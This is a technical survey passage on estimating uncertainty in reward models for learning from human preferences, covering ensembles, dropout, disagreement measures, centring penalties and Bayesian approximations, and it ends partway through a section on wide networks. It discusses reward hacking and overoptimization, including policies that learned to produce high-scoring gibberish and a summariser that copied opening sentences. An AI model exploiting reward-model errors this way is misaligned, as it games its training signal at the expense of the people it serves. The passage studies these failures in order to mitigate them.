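# Ensembles and Dropout as Measures of Uncertainty in Learning from Human Preferences

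## Learning from human comparisons, and what there is to be uncertain about

Learning from human preferences is a way of training AI systems for goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare pairs of outputs, and a model called the reward model learns from those comparisons to give any output a numerical score. A further stage of training or selection then favours outputs with high scores. The procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it is a standard step in training language models to do what people want.

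A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, and its scores can be badly wrong when it has to score outputs unlike any in that set. Researchers would therefore like a second number that indicates how far to trust each score. A common way to get one is to train several reward models (an ensemble) and measure how much they disagree. Another is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one model many times with random units switched off. In some settings the disagreement among models or runs is largest where the model is most wrong, but in others it is close to useless. No existing theory explains which to expect for reward models trained in practice.

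### From comparisons to a score

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, point out that a good summary of an article must be truthful but must also leave things out, and what to leave out is a value judgement. Choosing the better of two summaries is much easier than specifying what makes a summary good, but Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take over four years of full-time work.

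To build the reward model, developers usually start from a language model that has already learned from a large body of text. They replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a new layer that outputs a single number, and train the network on the comparisons. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that the probability of a person preferring response A to response B, given prompt x, depends only on the gap between their rewards:

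$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

where y⁺ is the response the person chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. Suppose the model scores A one point above B. If the person did choose A, the loss is 0.31; if they chose B, it is 1.31, and the resulting correction to the gap is almost three times as strong. If 73 people in 100 prefer A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1, so in principle the gap also records how divided people are.

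These formulas depend only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score changes neither the predictions nor the loss. This will matter when comparing scores from several models.

### What optimisation does to the errors

Developers put the trained reward model to work in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model (now called the policy) writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Model*, give the usual form of the quantity to maximise:

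$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The KL term measures how far the policy π has moved from the reference model it started from, and η sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses to the same prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the language model.

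Both procedures select for error along with quality. A score is the true reward plus some error, so the response with the highest score tends to be one whose error is positive. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid usually comes from a bidder who overestimated the item's value.

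Suppose one response in a thousand is gibberish that the reward model gives its top score, a flaw too rare to show up in a test of average accuracy. If the user is shown the highest-scoring of n responses, they see gibberish 0.1% of the time with n = 1, 1% with n = 10, nearly 10% with n = 100, and 63% with n = 1,000.

This is called overoptimization, where the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality falls. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the common trend in best-of-n sampling, in which performance rises and then falls as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, the expected true reward either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. Their title for the theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, because the theorem also allows steady improvement. Which case applies depends on the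 true quality of the top-scoring responses.

A further problem in reinforcement learning is that the policy comes to write kinds of text that the labellers never saw, because the comparisons were collected before it changed. Gleave and Irving cite earlier work in which the policy ended up producing high-scoring gibberish. The KL penalty limits this, but it penalises all changes to the policy, including those that lead to better answers. An estimate of where the reward model is unreliable would allow a more selective penalty.

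### Ignorance and disagreement among people

There are two different reasons to doubt a predicted preference. One is a lack of knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. Suppose the comparisons cover cooking, travel and programming but not inheritance law. Many reward functions will fit all the labels equally well but differ on which of two answers about a contested will is better.

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of responses to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One is a 356-word discussion of the considerations, and the other is a 53-word reply that it depends on personal preference. If people split evenly between the two, no model can predict the next person's choice better than chance, however many labels it has learned from. The uncertainty is then aleatoric, meaning that it comes from randomness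 in the labels.

People often disagree about which response in a pair is better. In two datasets where several people labelled each pair, Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in about 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Most of the disagreement came from differences in taste or from vague prompts, and comparatively little from labelling mistakes.

A single predicted probability can't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. A reward model may output 50% because it learned from many similar pairs on which people split evenly, or because its training data included nothing relevant. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the standard treatment, which places all the randomness in the label. Each response has one fixed true reward, and people choose noisily given the gap between the two rewards, so any uncertainty about the reward itself is epistemic. Lou and colleagues instead let the reward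 vary, on the grounds that people differ from one another and a single person's preferences shift with mood and context.

In practice, reward models often fail to capture disagreement among labellers. Developers commonly reduce several people's labels to a majority vote, which makes a 60–40 split look unanimous. Zhang and colleagues found that one large public reward model gave the response it favoured an average 76% chance of being preferred when most labellers had called the pair a tie, compared with 84% when labellers agreed on a winner. Training on every individual label did not solve the problem.

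*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) warns against treating the two kinds of uncertainty as absolute, because a change in what the model can observe may turn one into the other. In the necklace case, a model that had learned who likes long answers could predict some of the choices that seem random without that information. *Position* (2025) adds that researchers disagree about whether errors from choosing too limited a class of models count as aleatoric.

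### Uses of an uncertainty estimate

Labels cost money, so the most obvious use of uncertainty estimates is to decide which comparisons people should make. This is active learning, which aims to reach the same accuracy with fewer labels. The estimates can also discount doubtful rewards during optimisation, typically by subtracting a multiple of the uncertainty from the score, which favours responses with high scores and low uncertainty. They can also flag cases for people to review. Gleave and Irving mention "quality control" as an application but don't test it, and Lou and colleagues propose filtering out the responses on which their ensemble members diverge most.

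These uses do not all require the same measure of uncertainty. Choosing what to label requires an estimate of how much the model would learn from each label. Discounting requires an estimate of how large the error might be, in the same units as the reward. Flagging only requires a ranking that puts the worst cases near the top.

### Three meanings of "true uncertainty"

When a researcher asks whether disagreement measures the true uncertainty, "true uncertainty" can mean at least three things. Much of this distinction comes from Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), who argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that the usual two-way split has too few categories for all the quantities people want to discuss.

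Uncertainty about the reward can mean the spread of a Bayesian posterior. Updating a prior distribution over reward functions on the comparisons gives a distribution over the functions that are still plausible. The width of this posterior at a given input depends on the prior, the assumed noise and the data, but not directly on the true reward.

Another is the size of the model's error, the gap between its prediction and the true reward or preference probability. A third is the uncertainty that more data would remove. That depends on which data is collected, so Bickford Smith and colleagues define it relative to a loss function, a learning method and a policy for collecting labels.

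If the true reward is a draw from the posterior, the expected squared error of the posterior mean equals the posterior variance. This is the best reason to expect posterior spread to track error, but the condition is strong. The prior and the noise model must be right, the posterior must be computable, and even then the equality holds only on average. Bickford Smith and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a model's uncertainty is its own best estimate of its loss. They stress that this estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate, because it comes from the model's beliefs, which may be mistaken.

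The three can differ. A reward model with no training on inheritance law may still score a pair of answers correctly by luck, in which case the spread is wide but there is no error. A small spread with a large error is more dangerous. Gleave and Irving recount a summarisation project that collected 60,000 comparisons and produced a system that copied an article's opening sentences. Its developers blamed labellers under time pressure, who had favoured copies as a quick way of ensuring accuracy. A posterior updated on such labels would settle firmly on a reward for copying, and more labels from the same process would make the problem worse.

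*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses an example to separate spread from removable uncertainty. Put in terms of preferences, a hidden fair coin decides which of two answers about inheritance law people prefer, but has no influence on any other topic. All the training comparisons concern those other topics. However many of them are collected, the posterior on the coin stays fifty-fifty, so the epistemic uncertainty about inheritance law stays at one bit. A single comparison on inheritance law removes all of it. One therefore cannot tell from a single uncertainty number whether to collect more of the same data or different data.

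If the topic is only rare, and people's choices on it are somewhat noisy, Young shows that the uncertainty does shrink, but the number of labels needed grows as 1/η, where η is the share of comparisons that touch the topic. If one comparison in 10,000 is relevant, a few hundred more from the same source will hardly reduce the uncertainty.

Methods that discount doubtful rewards depend on a link between disagreement and error. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) explicitly assumes that a function of the uncertainty bounds the size of the reward's misspecification. The copying example violates any such bound that goes to zero when disagreement does. Because optimisation selects for high scores whether or not they are accurate, a small region of confident error could be enough to defeat the method. The central question about these methods is whether real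 ensembles satisfy something like this bound, and why they would. *RewardUQ*, a systematic comparison of the methods, lists the theory of epistemic uncertainty in reward models among the under-explored topics.

### Getting the order right and getting the size right

An uncertainty estimate can rank inputs correctly from most to least doubtful and still be wrong about how doubtful each one is. Multiplying every estimate by ten, for example, doesn't change the ranking. Such an error is harmless when the estimates are only used to pick the hundred most doubtful cases for human review, but it can matter when the uncertainty is subtracted from a response's score. Suppose response A scores 3.0 with an uncertainty of 0.2, and response B scores 2.5 with an uncertainty of 0.1. After subtraction, A is ahead, 2.8 to 2.4. If both uncertainties were ten times larger, B would be ahead, 1.5 to 1.0. A developer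 can correct a constant factor by tuning a multiplier on the uncertainty, but a single multiplier can't correct an error that varies between kinds of input.

Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, people choose the response it favours in 80% of the pairs where it predicts 80%, and likewise for other probabilities. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins and averages the absolute difference between predicted and observed frequency across bins, weighting each bin by its number of pairs.

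A model can be well calibrated without indicating which of its predictions are wrong. For example, a model that assigns 75% to its preferred response in every pair, and is right on three quarters of them, is perfectly calibrated, but it assigns the same probability to the pairs it gets wrong as to those it gets right. Young's fifty-fifty prediction on the missing topic also passes every calibration test. Gleave and Irving found a milder version of this problem in real reward models. Their ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated, but disagreement among its members was only weakly related to error. For best-of-n sampling, the choice of test set also matters, because the procedure uses only the highest-scoring candidates. *Whether or Where?* (2026) therefore studies how score rank relates to true quality within a fixed pool of candidates.

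The size of the disagreement between reward models is especially hard to interpret because the training loss fixes only the gaps between scores. Two models whose scores differ by a constant predict exactly the same preferences, but the constant still adds to the variance of their scores. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same data scored the same responses, and the variance of their scores ranged from 3 to 14. A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2, and a gap of 2 between two responses' scores moves the predicted preference from 50% to 88%. Variances this large would therefore mean serious disagreement if they came from the gaps between scores, but they can also come from constant offsets. *RewardUQ* includes a training term that pulls scores towards zero for this reason, and notes that people often overlook this step in practice.

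## How ensembles and dropout produce a number for uncertainty

To measure disagreement, a developer needs several predictions for the same pair of responses and a formula that reduces them to one number. Developers commonly get the predictions in one of half a dozen ways and use one of four formulas. The choice affects how much computation is needed and which pairs are rated as uncertain.

### Several reward models from the same comparisons

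Random numbers set the starting weights of any new layer in a neural network and the order of the training data. A seed fixes these numbers, so the simplest way to build an ensemble is to repeat the training with a different seed for each member. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward networks for mazes and simulated robots and found that different seeds alone gave a diverse enough set of reward functions.

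With language models, a new seed changes much less. Gleave and Irving gave each member a copy of the same pretrained model with a new random final layer, then fine-tuned the whole network. The members start with the same representation of text and differ only in the weights of the final layer. They diverge during fine-tuning, which can change every layer.

Members can also differ in their data. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave each member a bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement and equal in size to the full set of n comparisons, so some comparisons appear several times and others not at all. The chance that a sample misses a given comparison is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. Gleave and Irving used a simpler version, flipping a coin for each member and comparison to set a weight of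 0 or 2 that stays fixed throughout training. Each member then learns from about half of the comparisons, and any two members share about a quarter of the full dataset. The drawback is that every member sees less data than a single model would.

An ensemble of K complete reward models takes K times as much compute and storage as a single model. Using only a few members reduces this burden but makes the standard deviation of their scores noisy. If the scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard deviation of five of them would typically be off by about 35%, and that of twenty by about 16%. Much of the work on reward ensembles has therefore gone into reducing the compute and storage each member needs.

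### Cheaper members

An ensemble takes the least compute when its members share one frozen language model. The model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Several small networks, called heads, then each turn that embedding into a score. *RewardUQ* uses twenty heads, each with two layers of 128 units. For an embedding of 2,560 numbers, each head has about 350,000 parameters, so twenty have about 7 million, compared with billions in the language model. Scoring a response takes one pass through the language model for any number of heads.

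The heads differ only in their random starting weights, and training on the same data could erase much of that difference. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the training loss that penalises each head for moving far from its starting weights. This penalty cannot recover information that the embedding leaves out. If two responses have the same embedding, each head gives both the same score, so the ensemble shows no disagreement about which is better.

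The shared layers need not be frozen. *FRESH* (Xiao, Clark and colleagues, 2020), a system that learns Atari games with help from human feedback, trains the heads together with the layers below them, each head on its own bootstrap sample. It uses "good" and "bad" labels rather than comparisons, but the same construction works for both.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, allows members to differ inside the language model as well. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and learns a small correction to it:

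$$W = W_0 + BA$$

Here W₀ has d rows and d columns, A has r rows, and B has r columns. With d = 4,096 and r = 16, the full matrix has 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. An ensemble stores the language model once and adds one set of corrections per member. But the corrections change the computation in every layer, so scoring with eight adapters still requires eight passes through the language model. *RewardUQ* used eight adapters of rank 16, and ran them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because of the computation required.

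LoRA training normally starts with B at zero, so the correction BA is also zero and every member begins with a language model identical to the original. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that plain LoRA ensembles gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, and suspected that the members were too alike. They added a term to the training objective that pushes the adapters to differ. The term is computed from a tall matrix made by stacking the A matrices of all N members. This matrix has rank r if the members are identical and rank Nr if they are all linearly independent.

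Rank is hard to optimise directly, so Zhai and colleagues maximise the nuclear norm (the sum of the stack's singular values) divided by the Frobenius norm. The division keeps the term from rewarding large weights. For five adapters of rank 16, where the rows of each A are perpendicular and of length one, the ratio is 4 if the adapters are identical and 8.9 if the rows of different adapters are also perpendicular to each other.

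It is unclear what the resulting spread means. The added term measures differences between weights, and different weights can still produce the same scores. Zhai and colleagues also fit the comparisons with the average of the members' rewards, not each member's own reward. Two members that put the reward gap between a pair of responses at 3 and −1 have the same loss as two members that both put it at 1. The labels therefore constrain the average but barely constrain how far apart the members are. *RewardUQ* avoids this by giving every head or adapter its own loss.

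### Separate pretraining

All the ensembles of language reward models described so far start from a single pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) instead pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The seed determined both a model's starting weights and which part of the text corpus it was trained on, since training ended before any model had gone through the whole corpus once.

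Eisenstein and colleagues then fine-tuned each of the five pretrained models five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. This let them build some ensembles whose members differ only in the fine-tuning seed and others whose members differ in pretraining. On held-out comparisons like those in the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time in both tasks where the researchers checked.

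Pretraining each ensemble member separately repeats the most expensive step in building a language model, and most developers cannot afford to do this at current model sizes. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models, so others can at least build such ensembles at the sizes of those models.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop a network from relying too much on any single unit. At each training step, it switches off a random selection of the units in a layer. Developers normally turn dropout off after training so that the network gives the same output for the same input, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. Shin and colleagues apply dropout to the last layer of a single reward network during training. At prediction time, they pass each stretch of robot behaviour through the network many times, with different units off each time, and treat the results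 as a distribution.

Suppose four units in the last layer contribute 1.2, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.5 to a response's score, for a total of 2.0. With a dropout rate of 10%, each unit is off in about one pass out of ten, and the usual implementation divides the remaining contributions by 0.9 to keep the average at 2.0. A pass with every unit on gives a score of 2.22. A pass without the second unit gives 1.33, and one without the third gives 2.78. The standard deviation of the scores over many passes measures uncertainty, as the standard deviation over ensemble members does.

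When comparing two responses, it matters whether both are scored with the same units dropped. If the responses are nearly identical, dropping the same units changes both scores by about the same amount, so the gap between them hardly changes. Dropping different units for each response would make the gap vary from pass to pass, even though the network has no basis for preferring either one.

Dropout needs only one trained model, but Xiao and colleagues chose bootstrapped heads because dropout takes longer at prediction time. The slowdown is smaller when dropout affects only the last layer, because the layers below it have to run only once.

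*RewardUQ* tests a version of Monte Carlo dropout that has no separate reward model. It starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model itself on the comparisons. The policy that maximises expected reward minus a KL penalty with weight η has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\eta}$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

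$$r(x,y) = \eta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \eta \log Z(x)$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The trained language model therefore contains an implicit reward, which is high for responses that training has made more likely. Suppose η = 0.1 and training has made response A about 400 times more likely (a log ratio of 6) and response B about 55 times less likely (a log ratio of −4). The difference in reward is then 0.1 × (6 + 4) = 1, and the predicted preference for A is 73%.

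To get an uncertainty from this, *RewardUQ* inserts a dropout layer just before the layer that predicts the next word. It samples twenty patterns of switched-off units and computes the probability of the response under each. It then converts these probabilities into implicit rewards and takes their mean and standard deviation. Dropout is also on during training, with the same pattern for both responses in a pair. The developer has to choose the dropout rate, and *RewardUQ* tried 1%, 5% and 10%.

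### Four formulas for disagreement

Each method yields K predictions for a pair of responses A and B. For ensemble member k (or dropout pass k), gₖ is the predicted reward of A minus that of B, and pₖ = σ(gₖ) is the corresponding probability that people prefer A. The average of these K probabilities is p̄.

The standard deviation of rewards is the most common measure where the aim is to discount doubtful scores, and both Zhai and colleagues and *RewardUQ* use it. For one response y to prompt x it is

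$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y) - \bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

The standard deviation has the same units as the reward, which is necessary for using it to discount the reward. Zhai and colleagues calculate it by dividing by K, the number of ensemble members, instead of K − 1, which makes the result about 11% smaller with five members.

For choosing comparisons to label, Gleave and Irving use the variance of the preference probabilities:

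$$V = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(p_k - \bar p)^2$$

The vote split is a cruder measure. If a fraction q of the members favour A, it equals q(1 − q), which is 0 when all members agree and 0.25 when they divide evenly. Shin and colleagues use it, following Christiano and colleagues, who asked people about the pairs on which the reward models' predictions had the highest variance.

Shin and colleagues also test mutual information, which compares the entropy of the averaged prediction with the average entropy of the individual predictions:

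$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k), \qquad H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Mutual information is therefore large when the members are individually confident but contradict each other. It measures how much one more label is expected to reveal about which member is right, assuming each is equally likely to be right beforehand.

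Suppose five reward models put A's reward minus B's at 2, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. The corresponding probabilities that A is preferred are 0.88, 0.73, 0.62, 0.38 and 0.27, with an average of 0.58. Three of the five models give A the higher reward, so the vote split is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The entropy of the average probability is 0.68 nats (units based on natural logarithms), the average of the five entropies is 0.57, and the mutual information is the difference, 0.11. The mutual information can be at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, which occurs when half the models are certain of A and the other half are certain of B.

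Suppose instead that all five models give a gap of exactly 0, so each predicts that people are evenly split. Their average prediction is 0.50, which looks about as uncertain as 0.58, but every measure of disagreement is zero. The entropy of the average and the average entropy are both 0.69.

*RewardUQ* uses a decomposition of variance that makes the same distinction. The variance of a yes-or-no label with probability p̄ is p̄(1 − p̄), which always equals V plus the average of pₖ(1 − pₖ). This gives 0.2442 = 0.0506 + 0.1936 in the first example and 0.25 = 0 + 0.25 in the second. *RewardUQ* calls V the epistemic part and the average the aleatoric part. That reading depends on whether the ensemble members represent the posterior well, which we can't tell from the arithmetic.

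Two further sets of gaps show how far the measures can diverge:

| Reward gaps of the five models | Average probability | Standard deviation of gaps | Variance of probabilities | Vote split | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1 | 0.58 | 1.19 | 0.051 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, −0.01, −0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.000006 | 0.24 | 0.00001 |
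| 8, 6, 5, 4, 3 | 0.99 | 1.92 | 0.0003 | 0 | 0.01 |

In the third row, all the models predict close to a toss-up, but the vote split is as high as in the first row because it depends only on the sign of each gap. With five members, the vote split can also take only three values (0, 0.16 and 0.24), so many pairs tie when a developer ranks thousands of them.

The fourth row has the largest standard deviation, but all five models give A at least a 95% chance, so they would learn little from a person's comparison of that pair. However, a gap of 3 and a gap of 8 create very different incentives for a policy trained to maximise the reward. Because the logistic function flattens out at large gaps, a measure based on probabilities is a reasonable guide for labelling but can miss disagreement that matters during optimisation.

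### Constants that change no preference

The table lists the standard deviation of gaps. A method that discounts doubtful responses usually needs a number for each individual response, so it uses the standard deviation of that response's scores. Comparisons alone do not determine this number, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores leaves the gaps unchanged. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the constant can even differ for every prompt.

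The problem can inflate the numbers and also change which response a method chooses. For example, if one reward model scores response A at 4 and response B at 1, and a second scores A at 0 and B at 1, they agree on B's score but differ by 4 on A's, so A's score looks uncertain. A method that subtracts one standard deviation from the average score gives A a score of 2 − 2.83 = −0.83 and B a score of 1 − 0 = 1, so it chooses B.

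If 4 is added to both of the second model's scores, B still scores one point higher than A in that model. But both models now give A a score of 4, and their scores for B differ by 4. The same method now gives A 4 and B 0.17, so it chooses A. The addition changes no predicted preference, but it reverses which response is chosen and which appears uncertain.

Taking the minimum or median score across members has the same weakness, and Eisenstein and colleagues call such statistics meaningless if the models' scores are offset by different constants. The constants don't affect how the plain average ranks responses to one prompt, because they shift every response's average equally. They also don't affect the variance of probabilities, the vote split or mutual information, which depend only on the gaps between responses' scores within each member.

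The training term that pulls scores towards zero, known as a centring penalty, comes from Eisenstein and colleagues. In the form that *RewardUQ* adds to each member's loss, it is

$$\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)} \big(r_k(x,y^+) + r_k(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

where n is the number of training comparisons and γ is a small positive weight. A model that scores a pair at 5 and 4 has a sum of 9 and pays 81γ/n. If it moves the scores to 0.5 and −0.5, the gap is still 1 and the penalty is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues print the term with a plus sign in an objective that training maximises, which would drive scores away from zero. It has to be subtracted there.

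In the example with two models, centring moves the first model's scores to 1.5 and −1.5 and the second's to −0.5 and 0.5. The standard deviation is then 1.41 for both A and B. Equal values make sense because the models disagree only about the gap between A and B, and the comparisons give no reason to attribute that disagreement to one response rather than the other.

However, centring is a convention that adds no knowledge. It puts the midpoint of every pair at zero, whether both responses are excellent or both are terrible. Training also only encourages centring on the training prompts, without enforcing it, so a model's scores may still be off-centre on a new prompt. *RewardUQ* calls centring crucial, but its search for the best settings for its ensembles of heads set γ to zero for three of the ten language models it built on.

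Other methods handle the constant differently. Christiano and colleagues normalise each ensemble member's rewards separately before averaging them. This removes one overall constant per member, which is enough for a single robot task but not for a language model whose constants vary by prompt. Reward models trained on ratings of individual responses don't have this problem, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, because a rating fixes the level of a score as well as the gaps between scores. DPO's implicit reward without the Z(x) term also has a built-in reference level, because a language model's probabilities sum to one and it can't make every response more likely at once.

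### The Laplace approximation on a linear head

Researchers often compare ensembles and dropout with a Bayesian method that needs only one model. It freezes the language model and computes the reward from the embedding z with a single linear layer, r = θᵀz. The weights θ have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The exact posterior has no simple formula because of the logistic function in the Bradley-Terry model, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the most probable weights. The inverse of that Gaussian's covariance is the matrix H, which describes how sharply the posterior curves around its peak:

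$$H = \lambda I + \sum_{i} w_i\,(z_i^{+} - z_i^{-})(z_i^{+} - z_i^{-})^{\top}, \qquad w_i = p_i(1-p_i)$$

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^{\top} H^{-1} z}$$

Here zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected responses in comparison i, and pᵢ is the predicted probability of the observed choice. Each comparison adds to H along the direction in which its two responses differ. The uncertainty is small for embeddings along directions the comparisons cover well, and close to its prior value elsewhere.

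Suppose embeddings have two features and λ is 1. There are 100 comparisons, each between responses that differ only in the first feature, by one unit, and all the predictions are near 50%. Each comparison has a weight of 0.25, so the entry of H for the first feature is 1 + 25 = 26, while the entry for the second is still 1. A response with embedding (1, 0) has an uncertainty of 1/√26, or about 0.20. One with embedding (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1, as if there were no data.

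A feature that always has the same value in both responses to a prompt acts like the additive constant. It cancels from every difference zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻, so no amount of data reduces the uncertainty about its weight. That uncertainty is included in the estimate for any individual response with the feature. Replacing z with the difference between the two responses' embeddings removes this uncertainty and gives the uncertainty of the gap between their rewards.

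*RewardUQ* follows earlier work in dropping the weights wᵢ, which reduces the computation needed to update H as new labels arrive. Since no weight can exceed 0.25, dropping them makes each comparison count at least four times as much. In the example, the uncertainty for the first feature falls from 0.20 to 0.10. *RewardUQ* then turns uncertainties into confidence intervals by taking half a standard deviation on either side of the reward for the Bayesian head, and two standard deviations for the ensemble of heads and for dropout. Uncertainties from different methods are therefore not comparable.

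## When ensemble disagreement equals Bayesian uncertainty, and when it does not

The reward models in an ensemble train on the same comparisons, or on overlapping samples of them, so they make similar predictions for pairs like those in the data. The training loss does not require them to agree on other pairs. Where the comparisons do not determine a prediction, each model's prediction depends on its random starting weights and the order of its training data. Disagreement should therefore be small where there is plenty of data and large where there is little, like the width of a Bayesian posterior.

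For linear models with Gaussian noise, ensemble disagreement can be made exactly equal to Bayesian uncertainty. The theory guarantees less as reward models get further from that case.

### Drawing from the posterior by training repeatedly

Suppose a model predicts θᵀx for an input x. The weights θ have a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance λ in every direction, and each label is the true value plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a simple recipe gives an exact draw from the posterior. Draw weights θ̃ from the prior, add fresh noise of variance σ² to every label to get ỹ, and find the θ that minimises

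$$\sum_i (\tilde y_i - \theta^\top x_i)^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}\,\|\theta - \tilde\theta\|^2$$

Repeating this with new random draws gives an ensemble whose members are independent samples from the posterior, so their variance estimates the posterior variance.

A model with a single weight shows why this works. Let the prior and noise variances both be 1, and let there be one observation with x = 1 and a label of 2. The posterior has mean 1 and variance 1/2. Each ensemble member minimises (ỹ − θ)² + (θ − θ̃)², so its weight is halfway between ỹ and θ̃. Across members, ỹ varies around 2 and θ̃ around 0, each with variance 1, so the members' weights have mean 1 and variance (1 + 1)/4 = 1/2. With only one of the two sources of randomness, the variance would be 1/4, and with neither, all members would be identical.

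The method is older than its use in deep learning. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (Antorán, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) calls it "sample-then-optimise" and credits it to Papandreou and Yuille (2010). *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel* (He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh, 2020) traces related ideas back to astrophysics. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) shows that drawing a random function from the prior and then correcting it with the noisy labels gives the same sample. In the example, the correction moves θ̃ halfway to ỹ. Far from the data the correction has little effect, so the members still differ by as much as the prior draws did.

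*RewardUQ*'s ensembles of heads use part of this recipe. The penalty for moving away from the starting weights acts as the second term, with the starting weights as θ̃. But all the heads train on the same unperturbed labels, so their variance is too small by a factor that grows with the amount of data. With 99 observations instead of one, the single-weight model has a posterior variance of 1/100, but an ensemble without label noise has a variance of 1/10,000. In a direction with no data, both variances are 1. Such an ensemble would be far too confident about familiar inputs relative to unfamiliar ones.

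### Two versions that differ in deep networks

In Osband and colleagues' second version, each member is the sum of a fixed random function, called a prior function, and a trainable function. Training fits the sum to the perturbed labels and penalises the size of the trainable part. For linear models this is the same as pulling the weights towards a prior draw, but for neural networks the two methods gave very different results.

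One experiment used a grid in which an agent moves down one row at a time, choosing left or right. Each move right carries a small penalty, and only an agent that moves right at every step gets the reward at the end. If the agent explores at random, the number of attempts it needs grows as 2ᴺ for a grid with N rows. Osband and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 networks on bootstrap samples. Adding prior functions let the ensemble solve large grids, with a learning time that grew roughly as N³. Pulling the weights towards their starting values gave little or no benefit over a plain bootstrap ensemble. Osband and colleagues suggest that in a large network a penalty on the weights may do little to control the outputs.

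Prior functions also help when the bootstrap fails to make the members disagree. If every observed reward is zero, every bootstrap sample contains only zeros, and all the members may learn to predict zero even in states the agent has never visited. Each member's fixed random function makes this less likely, because the member would have to learn to cancel it where it has no data.

These experiments show that the added spread helps an agent explore, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a known posterior. Osband and colleagues describe their linear analysis as a "sanity check", not as proof that the method works in more complex settings. *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2018) calls pulling weights towards prior draws "anchored ensembling" and reports that it did better than ordinary ensembles on regression, image classification, sentiment analysis and reinforcement learning. It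 also proves that the method can recover the true posterior when the prior and the likelihood, as functions of the weights, are jointly normal.

### Wide networks and frozen features

A very wide neural network behaves almost as if it were linear in its weights, because each weight hardly moves during training. He et al. use this limit to ask whether an ordinary ensemble, with no added noise or prior functions, samples from a posterior. The answer depends on two quantities. One is how strongly the predictions for two inputs vary together across random initialisations. The other, the neural tangent kernel, is how much a training step that raises the prediction for one input also raises it for the other.

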